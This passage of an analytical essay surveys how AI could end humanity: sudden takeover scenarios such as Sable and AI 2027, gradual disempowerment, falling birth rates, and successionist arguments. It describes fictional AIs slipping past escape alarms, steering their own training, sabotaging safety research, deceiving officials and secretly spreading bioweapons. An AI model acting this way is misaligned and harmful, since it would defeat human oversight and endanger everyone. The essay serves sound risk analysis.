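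Galvanic has several safeguards against escape, which all worked on earlier models, but Sable's way of thinking changes so much during the sixteen hours that the alarm doesn't go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when the book came out, but this would attract attention, so it solves a few other problems instead. While solving them, it also repeats certain thoughts to influence what its later versions will think, because Galvanic's next round of training will reinforce whatever seems to have led to the right answers.

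Copies of Sable then break into Galvanic and replace an upcoming smaller model with one that Sable prefers. Sable also builds narrower, obedient AIs to help it, including one that specialises in biomedicine. A pandemic eventually follows, in several waves. The catastrophe is therefore less sudden than in the argument the story illustrates, because people who live through several waves know that something is badly wrong, even if they don't suspect an AI.

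*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) describes a more sudden killing and a much earlier warning. The scenario has two endings, and everyone dies in the "race" ending. By September 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 doing its research at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 cares about its research and its own influence, and hardly at all about people. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is going to let it design its own successor.

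An older AI then notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its thinking, which suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging the work. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and foreign leaders demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and humans remain in charge.

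The successor, Agent-5, works for Agent-4. It could perhaps attempt a coup immediately, but people might still shut it down, so it gives politicians excellent advice and gradually gains their trust. December 2027 is probably the last month when people have a chance of keeping control, and most of them spend it enjoying a booming economy and good new apps.

Over the next two years, American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to build huge numbers of robots and weapons. The AIs then propose a peace deal in which a single new AI replaces them both, but the new AI secretly serves a compromise between their aims. By mid-2030, people are in the way of its factories. It kills most of them within hours, using a biological weapon it has already spread in secret, and its drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

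Life before that day is comfortable. AI has cured most diseases and ended poverty. Some people pretend to do their old jobs, while others live on a generous basic income and enjoy extraordinary entertainment. Everyone knows that the machines could overpower them, but each week without an attack makes them more trusting. Those who predicted disaster are widely mocked. In the last three months, factories and solar panels spread across the prairies and icecaps with official permission.

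AI 2027's authors have since revised their dates. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Neither the note nor the proposal changes how the race ending plays out.

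Yudkowsky and Soares had less to revise. In *Resources for Part II*, the online notes to their scenario, they say the scenario isn't a prediction. They argue that any particular path is unlikely, but that many paths lead to the same outcome. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about extinction, but it doesn't help to show that the ending would be quiet, since some of those paths could include a war.

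### Running the world without people

In *AI 2027*, two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the killing. According to its summary, the AI waits until it has enough robots, since it would have to operate without people to maintain it, a requirement RAND identifies.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls AI systems "self-sufficient" if, after a plague killed every human, they could keep the power on, repair their machines, mine quartz, turn it into chips and continue to grow in number. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers such systems plausible within five to ten years.

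*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra says AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks it may never happen.

They disagree mainly about the physical work. Lee thinks robots' hands are far worse than ours, and a robot that wears out after a week isn't much use. Even with a good prototype, he would expect producing 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots to take another 10 to 20 years. Much of what chip workers know isn't written down. Lee thinks that if they all disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production.

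Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, so smarter AI could do much more with existing ones. Companies would profit from training AI to do chip workers' jobs, and a capable AI could also learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

Much depends on AI speeding up manufacturing. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra mentions, and doubled their output every year, they would take about thirteen years to make 100 million. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, about ten doublings above Cotra's figure. They get there so quickly because superintelligences design the robots and convert existing factories to make them.

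Nobody could hide an expansion like that, but it would look like an economic boom. Cotra and Lee would watch the number of robots, their cost, how easy they are to repair, and how much of chip-making and power generation still needs people. Investors would welcome improvements in any of these.

An AI might need less visible preparation in two cases. First, it might not have to replace every worker. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, but if that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could recruit or threaten the few it needed. It could then kill almost everyone else, although humanity would not be extinct while those workers were alive. Second, an AI might develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and need far fewer robots. The second case fits a sudden ending best because it requires the least visible construction, but it also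 depends most on technology that nobody has built.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. A great many AIs with roughly human abilities would be enough if they worked together.

His estimate starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second:

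10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. These copies would be equal in number to about 6% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more.

These AIs would also have a reason to behave until they could win, but winning without a struggle would be harder for them. Hundreds of millions of them, spread across many companies, would have to coordinate. They would also need somewhere safe to run, since people could attack or switch off the sites that held most of the servers. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit people to rent property for them, or acquire enough weapons that governments would hesitate to attack their base. He expects some AIs to cause trouble too early, and compares the situation to a revolution, in which people hold off attacking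 until they see a chance to win together.

Revolutions involve fighting, and people would have unusually good reasons to unite against one by AIs. Karnofsky also counts enslaving or confining humanity as defeating it, so the AIs might win without killing everyone.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks even weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover. The AIs might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no way except killing to be sure that people couldn't harm them.

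### What could spoil the surprise

An AI too weak to win might try anyway and fail in public. MIRI's own premises give it a reason to. An AI that wants to protect its goals can't always wait, because its developers may retrain or replace it next month, and a small chance of winning may be better than none. Both stories avoid this problem by having Sable influence its own training and Agent-4 build its own successor. An AI that could do neither might have to act despite poor odds.

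Even if an AI's attack failed publicly, the warning might not save anyone. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military incidents and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. The 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* illustrates how this could happen, but it follows a leaked memo, which is much easier to ignore than a failed attack that kills thousands of people. The vote is therefore a poor guide to what governments would do after such an attack.

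The attack might also leave survivors. RAND's doubts about isolated communities apply here too, because an attack that reached every major city might miss an island or a submarine. In *AI 2027*, drones kill these survivors, but that answers the objection only if the AI already has a self-sufficient robot economy and no enemies left.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the biological attack would work so well. He points out that the scenario gives only one side the benefits of superhuman AI, and asks what would happen if the defenders had it too. Kokotajlo answers in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the race ending ever works out how to make an AI loyal, so the defenders' AI would not help them. This is a fair answer about the story, but in reality the sudden ending requires that people have no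 strong AI they can trust, which is less certain than one company building a bad one.

Secrecy also becomes harder with several rival AIs, because one might expose another's plans or start a fight that people notice. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, but the two make a deal. They design their joint successor together, so that neither has to trust the other to keep a promise. *AI 2027* acknowledges that nobody could do this today, but expects it to be easy for AIs that have learned to control the goals of the systems they build. Karnofsky adds that AIs from similar training might have similar goals, and that even a balance of power among AIs wouldn't protect people if the AIs were willing to cooperate against them.

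If the rivals fought instead, people might be no safer. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, because each side might need to grab resources quickly to win. Soares doesn't expect long fights, since he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. Rivalry between several AIs therefore makes a silent killing less likely, but it raises the chance that people die in open conflict.

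If MIRI is right, people would get no warning early enough to act on, and there would be no war. The ending would be quiet in that sense, but it would also be the largest mass killing in history. The scenario in *AI 2027* is not entirely quiet, because *New York Times* readers learn that the AI may be out of control almost three years before it kills them.

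## The view that people would be pushed out slowly

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to turn on people once it can win. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their future even if no AI did that and every AI followed its instructions. Companies would replace workers with machines because machines were cheaper, governments would do the same with officials and soldiers, and eventually people would have nothing to bargain with.

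Kulveit's team begins by explaining why economies and governments now serve most people tolerably, though far from perfectly. People enforce this partly on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. But the team thinks another pressure matters more, one that is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so neither can treat people too badly for long without harming itself.

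AI could end institutions' dependence on people. If machines do the work, a government can neglect its citizens and still collect revenue, and people whom nobody employs can't go on strike. AI would also be better than people at exploiting existing bad incentives, so a company that profits from its customers' addictions could addict them more efficiently. Trouble in one institution would spread to the others until people had lost their influence over all of them and, in the extreme case, could no longer feed themselves.

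The early steps of this argument have a good deal of history behind them, and the last has much less.

### Workers and customers

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. These figures are connected because most people spend what they earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas mostly work for their own benefit, and the customer gets coffee because she can pay for it with money from her own job. If AI did her job and nobody replaced her income, companies would have less reason to make what she wants.

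Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. AI can increasingly do both, so a displaced worker may not have a more complicated job to move into.

Companies might not feel free to refuse to replace people with AI. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for machines. And if workers expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which makes the switch to AI more necessary.

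Wages could rise for much of this time. Kulveit's paper includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages grow at first, then collapse before machines can do every task.

A made-up economy shows how this could happen. Suppose making anything takes ten different jobs, and 100 people share them equally, ten to a job. Machines then become able to do eight of the jobs. The people move into the other two, 50 to a job, so the economy can produce five times as much. If a machine works as fast as a person, this takes 400 machines, 50 for each of the eight jobs. People are now the bottleneck, so their pay can rise about fivefold.

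Then machines learn a ninth job. If all 100 people did the tenth, the other nine jobs would need 900 machines, but suppose the economy has only 500. With 600 workers in total, counting both people and machines, it can put 60 on each job. The tenth job therefore takes only 60 people, and the other 40 have to compete with machines. Everyone's pay then falls to what a machine costs for the same work, even though one job in ten still needs a person.

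If the economy had built 900 machines in time, pay would have kept rising until the machines learned the last job. The timing of the collapse therefore depends on how quickly companies can build machines and how capable the machines are. Either way, high wages would not show that people's position was secure.

### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which recipes, songs and beliefs compete to be copied. Until now, only people could copy them. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do.

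AI now writes stories and songs and recommends them to people, and it may increasingly pass ideas to other AI systems. If it does, an ideology hostile to people could survive with few or no human followers.

The paper uses "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as its example of an idea that machines spread easily. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence for a culture that operates without people.

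People might enjoy the change. AIs can offer endless patience and affection as friends or partners, which may also affect how many children people have. Kulveit's team compares the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but who live in states that other people dominate.

None of this would kill anyone directly. Culture matters to the argument mainly because people who get their news, advice and perhaps most of their company from AI may find it harder to organise in their own defence.

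### Governments that don't need citizens

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens as they came to rely on them. A government that wants a productive economy has to educate its workers, and one that wants a motivated army may have to offer its soldiers political rights. This can happen even under dictators. According to the paper, investment in education was a substantial force behind the later move to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan.

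Dictators also need police officers and soldiers, who can join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force might do neither, and AI surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it began. AI companies would pay most of the taxes. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws, and explain existing ones.

The closest thing to a test of this view is the "rentier state", a country that gets its revenue from something like oil instead of from taxing its people. Such governments tend to be less accountable, but several of them, especially around the Persian Gulf, provide their citizens with free health care and cheap fuel. Their history is good evidence that people lose their say in politics when the state doesn't need them, but it does little to show that they also go hungry. An AI-run state might behave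 worse, because oil states still need human soldiers and have to worry about a revolt.

### Why the defences might fail together

People could try to use one institution to fix another, for example by having the government redistribute the profits of AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both the law and public opinion.

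Fixing one problem can also create another. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on a government that no longer needs them. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they can read and say. Giving voters more control over the government would help with both problems, but whoever controls the AI content would then have more to gain from manipulating voters.

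The paper suggests taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and limiting what AI systems can own. It predicts that these measures would mostly be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

This is a good case that no single defence is enough, but it doesn't show that all of them would fail. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco despite the lobbying, though Kulveit's team could reply that those governments still needed voters and workers at the time. If people set up strong protections while they still have leverage, those protections may outlast it.

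### Christiano's two halves and Critch's companies

The idea appeared before the paper, in Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He calls the two parts of his story "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

In the slow part, machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, but this is different from getting what people want. Police forces learn to reduce reported crime by hiding information and discouraging complaints. Investors own more and more on paper, but advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct, so they hand that work to machines as well.

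The slow part of Christiano's account doesn't end in extinction. In it, civilisation spreads through the stars, but human values are just one of many forces shaping it, and not an especially strong one.

Deaths are more likely in the abrupt part. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. Society comes to depend on them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few automated systems to fail, the disruption makes others fail, and the influence-seekers stop cooperating because they no longer gain by it. Christiano expects a lot of obvious destruction, but he also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and the machines ignore it.

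The slow part prepares the way for the abrupt one, because people who depend completely on machines can't switch them off. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the machines could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

In a 2021 essay, Andrew Critch described a slow process that does end in extinction. He imagined companies that automate their management and production, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals go faster. Eventually the companies form a "production web" that can supply everything they need. They no longer need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people. They gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and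 the oxygen in the air.

Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an "additional 50%" chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Critch thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

It is less obvious who would own these companies. If people still hold the shares, they could in principle vote to keep the farmland. Critch's ending requires the owners to lose control too, perhaps through the kind of manipulation Christiano describes, or because the law lets companies own themselves.

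### From powerlessness to hunger

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose economic influence. In their harsher version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and shelter even though the economy is enormously productive.

On this view, people would be pushed out mainly by rising prices. Machines and people both need land, energy and raw materials. Suppose everyone's income doubles, but AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until food costs five times as much. People could then buy only 40% as much food as before. Companies might also gradually stop making things for customers who spend so little, and nobody would maintain the infrastructure those products depend on. Entertainment might become almost free even as food became more expensive, because AI would make thinking cheap but wouldn't create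 more land.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about machines replacing farmland, people first lose the power to stop that from happening. Chatbots handle most business correspondence by 2026, and customers who reach a human get upset and ask for a machine. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and soon make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. They are pleasant company, and many argue forcefully that they are conscious, partly because people have trained them to. More and more countries give them legal rights. AI advisers to politicians do so well that some countries let AI systems stand for office.

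In one scenario, unionised robots enter the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to the people who created them. Soon robots produce and buy most goods, and humans are a minority of both customers and voters. Farmland is then converted to machine use, and in some regions pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines.

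People notice and protest, but they have neither money nor votes. The machines quickly put down the violent protests, and most of the remaining people die within a few years of the world abandoning farming. The ending is slow and nobody planned it, but it includes a revolt and a massacre. People who can see themselves starving have every reason to fight, so a slow ending is unlikely to stay peaceful unless something keeps them fed or persuades them not to resist. (Whether they would notice early enough to win is a separate question.)

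The story's dates are too early. In a city of 5 million people, 2% would mean about 100,000 robots, ten times the 10,000 that Cotra mentions as one year's production for the world. Later dates would not change the story's logic, and its assumptions about law matter more. Robots crowd people out because people gave them the rights to earn, own property and vote. A country that refused to grant those rights would still face competition from countries that did, but its farmland would still belong to people, who need food.

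### Chimpanzees and horses

Chimpanzees are a common comparison in arguments about what happens to a population that has lost its power. People have cleared much of their forest for farms, timber and mines, almost always without wishing them harm. This supports the claim that a more capable species can destroy another's home as a side effect.

The comparison with chimpanzees is less useful for judging whether the weaker species dies out. Perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees still live in the wild, partly because some people protect them. Machines might treat us better or worse than that, depending on their aims and on the resources needed to keep people alive. Chimpanzees never legally owned the forest or designed the humans who cleared it. People start out owning the property and controlling the courts and the off switches, and would have to lose or give away all of them.

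Working horses are a closer match for the economic argument, because people did keep them for their labour. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. At the peak, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their cropland to grow feed for these animals, and they planted other crops there once they had tractors. Much the same happens to human food in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

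Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter, though most didn't starve. Numbers later recovered to several million because people like riding. Unlike horses, people can own shares, claim a pension and have children without an employer's permission. The fate of horses is therefore a fair warning about what happens to the price of labour, but it is weak evidence about what would happen to people who have another source of income.

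### Living on ownership and transfers

The obvious reply to the whole argument is that people could live on this other income. If AI makes the world vastly richer, they could live on shares, or governments could tax the machines and pay everyone a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might work for a time, and in their milder scenario it keeps people comfortable.

If the economy grew a hundredfold, even 1% of its income would equal everything the world produces today. But the amount of land would stay the same. If machines spent the same share of their income on land as people did, people with 1% of the income might get only about 1% of the land. That is roughly a twelfth of the area that now grows crops, and with present methods it would feed well under a billion people. Better technology might grow far more food on it, or make food in factories. People would then need energy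 more than land, and would have to outbid the machines for it.

A basic income also depends on someone continuing to pay it. Recipients would have no work to withhold and perhaps no realistic way to revolt. Kulveit's team fears that a government supporting such citizens would gain economic power over them and feel less and less pressure to please them.

Owners may not be safe either, because ownership doesn't guarantee power when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the landowners didn't starve, and many of their descendants are still rich. Like the oil states, this example fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

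Societies also support many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners and children. They do this out of affection and duty as well as self-interest, though most pensioners can vote and most children have working parents.

Those in charge could use transfers to keep people alive for as long as they wanted to or had to. The slow route leads to extinction only if, everywhere, they no longer want to or have to. One generous country with control of its own land would be enough to prevent extinction, unless its neighbours' machines took the land or poisoned the air. I think this is the weakest part of Kulveit's argument about extinction, but it is a much smaller problem for the claim that people could lose control for good.

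### Would a takeover come first?

Slow replacement would take years, and a misaligned AI might seize power before the process had gone very far. Christiano's 2019 story assumed that AI would spread widely through society, and he wrote that if progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to a sudden takeover.

Christiano now expects fast progress. In November 2026, he said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and notes that he sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. It calls the idea that a government could be overthrown that soon an outlier view, since even most people in the AI safety community think such risks are more likely a few years away.

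Much of the new alarm comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

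The AI Futures Project pushed back its dates after publishing *AI 2027*, but has now brought them forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can replace the best researchers arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

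Public models are also improving quickly. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length, in human working time, of tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that public models are still improving quickly but are getting harder to measure.

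A long time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. The models did worse on the November tests that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

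Figures from inside OpenAI are also more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI says people remain central to its research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

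Both sets of evidence show rapid improvement, but they differ on how soon AI could do without human judgement. If AI's judgement keeps lagging, people will hold on to important decisions for longer, leaving more time for slow replacement. If the AI Futures Project is right, a takeover could come while most people still have jobs.

Fast progress leads to a takeover only if AI is misaligned or somebody uses it to seize power. If developers learn to make AI obedient, fast progress would instead speed up the replacement of workers. The process Kulveit describes would then happen over years, at least for office work. Physical work might take much longer, since Lee expects cheap, reliable robots to be decades away. Until then, people would still grow the food and repair the power lines, and could threaten to stop.

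## The view that humanity would dwindle or step aside by choice

The slow endings that Kulveit, Critch and Tsimerman describe finish in hunger. But humanity could also end with everyone fed, housed and safe, if people had too few children to replace themselves or agreed to leave the world to machines. Nobody would kill anyone in either case. Couples who have one child or none aren't trying to end humanity, whereas people who handed the world to a successor would know they were ending it.

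### Kak's forecast

Subhash Kak, who teaches computer science at Oklahoma State University, predicted in 2025 that the world's population could collapse from about 8 billion to 100 million by "2300 or 2380". NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025) quotes that date from his interview with the New York Post. Kak thinks computers will never be conscious but will do practically everything people now do, which would make people reluctant to have children destined for unemployment.

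He credits the figure to demographers but doesn't name them. His other evidence is that populations have been shrinking in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. He says these trends are very hard to reverse, though he doesn't claim they will continue. His forecast is therefore mostly an extrapolation from birth rates that were already low, with AI as a reason to think they won't recover. Even if the forecast is correct, a population of 100 million would be far from extinct.

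AI can't have started the decline in birth rates. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, find that they have fallen for decades in almost every rich country. The total fertility rate is below 1.5 in Japan, Canada, Greece and Italy, and at or below one in South Korea, Singapore and China. In Sweden it dropped from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.71 just before the Covid-19 pandemic, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Kak's argument depends on whether AI will push births lower still, or keep them low when they might have risen. It could do so by taking young people's jobs, by giving them companions that replace partners, or by making them doubt that their children would have a future.

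### Lost first jobs

Young people often wait for a steady job before they have children, so the disappearance of entry-level work could delay or prevent births. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such losses in payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. This left the exposed group about 19% smaller than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as the less exposed group.

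Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than firing more. Experienced workers saw no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson's team found no sign of economy-wide job losses. They warn that they haven't shown AI to be the cause. Part of the gap predates generative AI, and the gap shrinks when they account for workers' education.

Researchers have studied the next step, from fewer jobs to fewer babies, for longer. In *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (2025), the Princeton demographer Alícia Adserà cites many studies showing that unemployment and unstable contracts lower fertility. Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI, and their effects on fertility have been small. In *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (2024), Anelli, Giuntella and Stella found that births within marriage fell in the parts of the United States most exposed to robots, but births outside marriage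 rose and the overall fertility rate didn't change.

Sweden has some of the best data, because its population registers record individual births, marriages and divorces. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) linked these records for 1994–2017 to the number of robots in each industry. Less educated people had fewer children and divorced more if robots were spreading in their industry. Highly educated people were unaffected or did slightly better. The two effects partly cancelled out, so the researchers think robots explain little of the fall in Swedish births.

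AI may not repeat this pattern, because it threatens different workers' jobs. Robots replaced factory workers and made some graduates more valuable, but AI can do much of a junior programmer's job. It could therefore lower births among graduates, whom robots had spared. But Adserà notes that educated workers, especially women, are also well placed to gain from AI, because it makes many of them more productive.

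Higher incomes could even raise the birth rate. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes people richer and they have slightly more children. The result depends on how easily employers can replace workers with AI. When AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to workers, wages and births rise if employers increase the ratio of AI to workers by less than about 3%, and fall if they increase it by more. The paper calls the larger increase empirically implausible. But Kulveit argues that AI will become much easier to swap for people than any earlier machine, so the model is reassuring mainly about the years before that happens.

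### Companions in place of partners

AI companions are chatbots that play the part of a girlfriend, boyfriend or friend. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess, a campaigner for higher birth rates, worries that these chatbots will draw young people away from dating. He admits he is speculating.

The companions are certainly popular. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, surveyed young American adults who were dating, engaged or married, and 15% of them regularly used an AI romantic companion. Half of the users wished that their real partner behaved more like the AI. Users also had less stable relationships, but Willoughby's team surveyed everyone only once and can't tell which came first. Unhappy couples may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may make couples unhappy. The study has no data on births. (It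 was co-published by the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage.)

Single people matter more here because Hess fears that they will never look for a partner. In a survey of adults under 40, described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, only 7% of those without a partner were open to a romance with an AI. A quarter of young adults thought AI could replace real-life romance, but they may have been thinking of other people's romances rather than their own.

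Smartphones provide the best reason to take this channel seriously. Until 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network, which covered some counties and not others. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) compares births in the two kinds of county and estimates that the iPhone explains 33–52% of the fall in births per woman of childbearing age. The paper finds no effect when it repeats the test with the coverage of rival networks, which had no iPhones. In surveys from the period, people reported spending less time together in person, having less sex and watching more pornography, which suggests a mechanism.

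The effect was largest among teenagers, but sceptics point out that American teenage births had been falling since the early 1990s (AFP, *Killing The Mood*, 2026). Some of the missing births may also have been postponed, but Myers and Hooper find that the iPhone reduced births among older women too, so it probably did more than delay them. If a phone could have such an effect by being entertaining, a machine that imitates a partner could plausibly have a larger one. The machine would also be competing with the phone, which has already taken much of the time people used to spend together.

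### Doubts about children's prospects

Kak's own explanation, that people won't want children who can never find work, has the least evidence. Young Americans are increasingly worried about AI, and worry about job losses is rising, according to the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). But people can worry about AI and have children anyway. Many of the countries with the highest birth rates are among the poorest, so poor prospects don't deter people from having children in every country. Poor prospects may deter them mainly where parents expect to give a child an expensive education and a career.

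The evidence about people's present circumstances is better. The United Nations Population Fund's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026) reports on the agency's survey of more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries. Most wanted children, usually two. Among those still childless at 35 to 39, 79% of men and 72% of women wanted to become parents. They said they most needed financial security, a stable job and emotional readiness first.

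AI could remove some of these obstacles as well as add to them. Adserà cites a survey in which 65 AI experts in Japan and Britain estimated that, on average, machines could take over 39% of the time spent on unpaid work at home within ten years, but only 28% of the time spent looking after people. She also expects AI to improve fertility treatment, though richer couples may benefit most. It remains uncertain which way births will go, but the evidence so far supports a modest further fall better than a collapse.

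The UNFPA survey also casts doubt on calling low fertility a choice. Kearney and Levine partly disagree. They think parenthood has become less central to people's lives as norms changed and people gained other ways to spend time and money. Both accounts may be right about someone who would like two children but wants a career, a home and the right partner first. If humanity dwindled because billions of people put off having children in this way, many would regret it, and hardly anyone would have chosen extinction.

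### Extinction without an heir

A few people want humanity to die out by choice. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks everyone to stop having children so that other species can recover from the damage people do. Its motto is "May we live long and die out", and it opposes killing anyone.

The movement doesn't want machines to replace humanity. A machine economy that covered the land with factories and solar panels might be at least as bad for forests and animals as the human one. Successionists accept the end of humanity for almost the opposite reason, which is that they expect something greater to follow.

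### The case for a successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* treats intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which has become successionism's most lasting image. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and do things they couldn't. In a later book, *Robot*, he wrote that we should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected that people would first retire comfortably on the wealth that robot companies produced.

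Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, made a similar case in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. He asked, "Why would we want greater beings kept subservient?" and argued that people should prepare for succession and take pride in it instead of resisting it.

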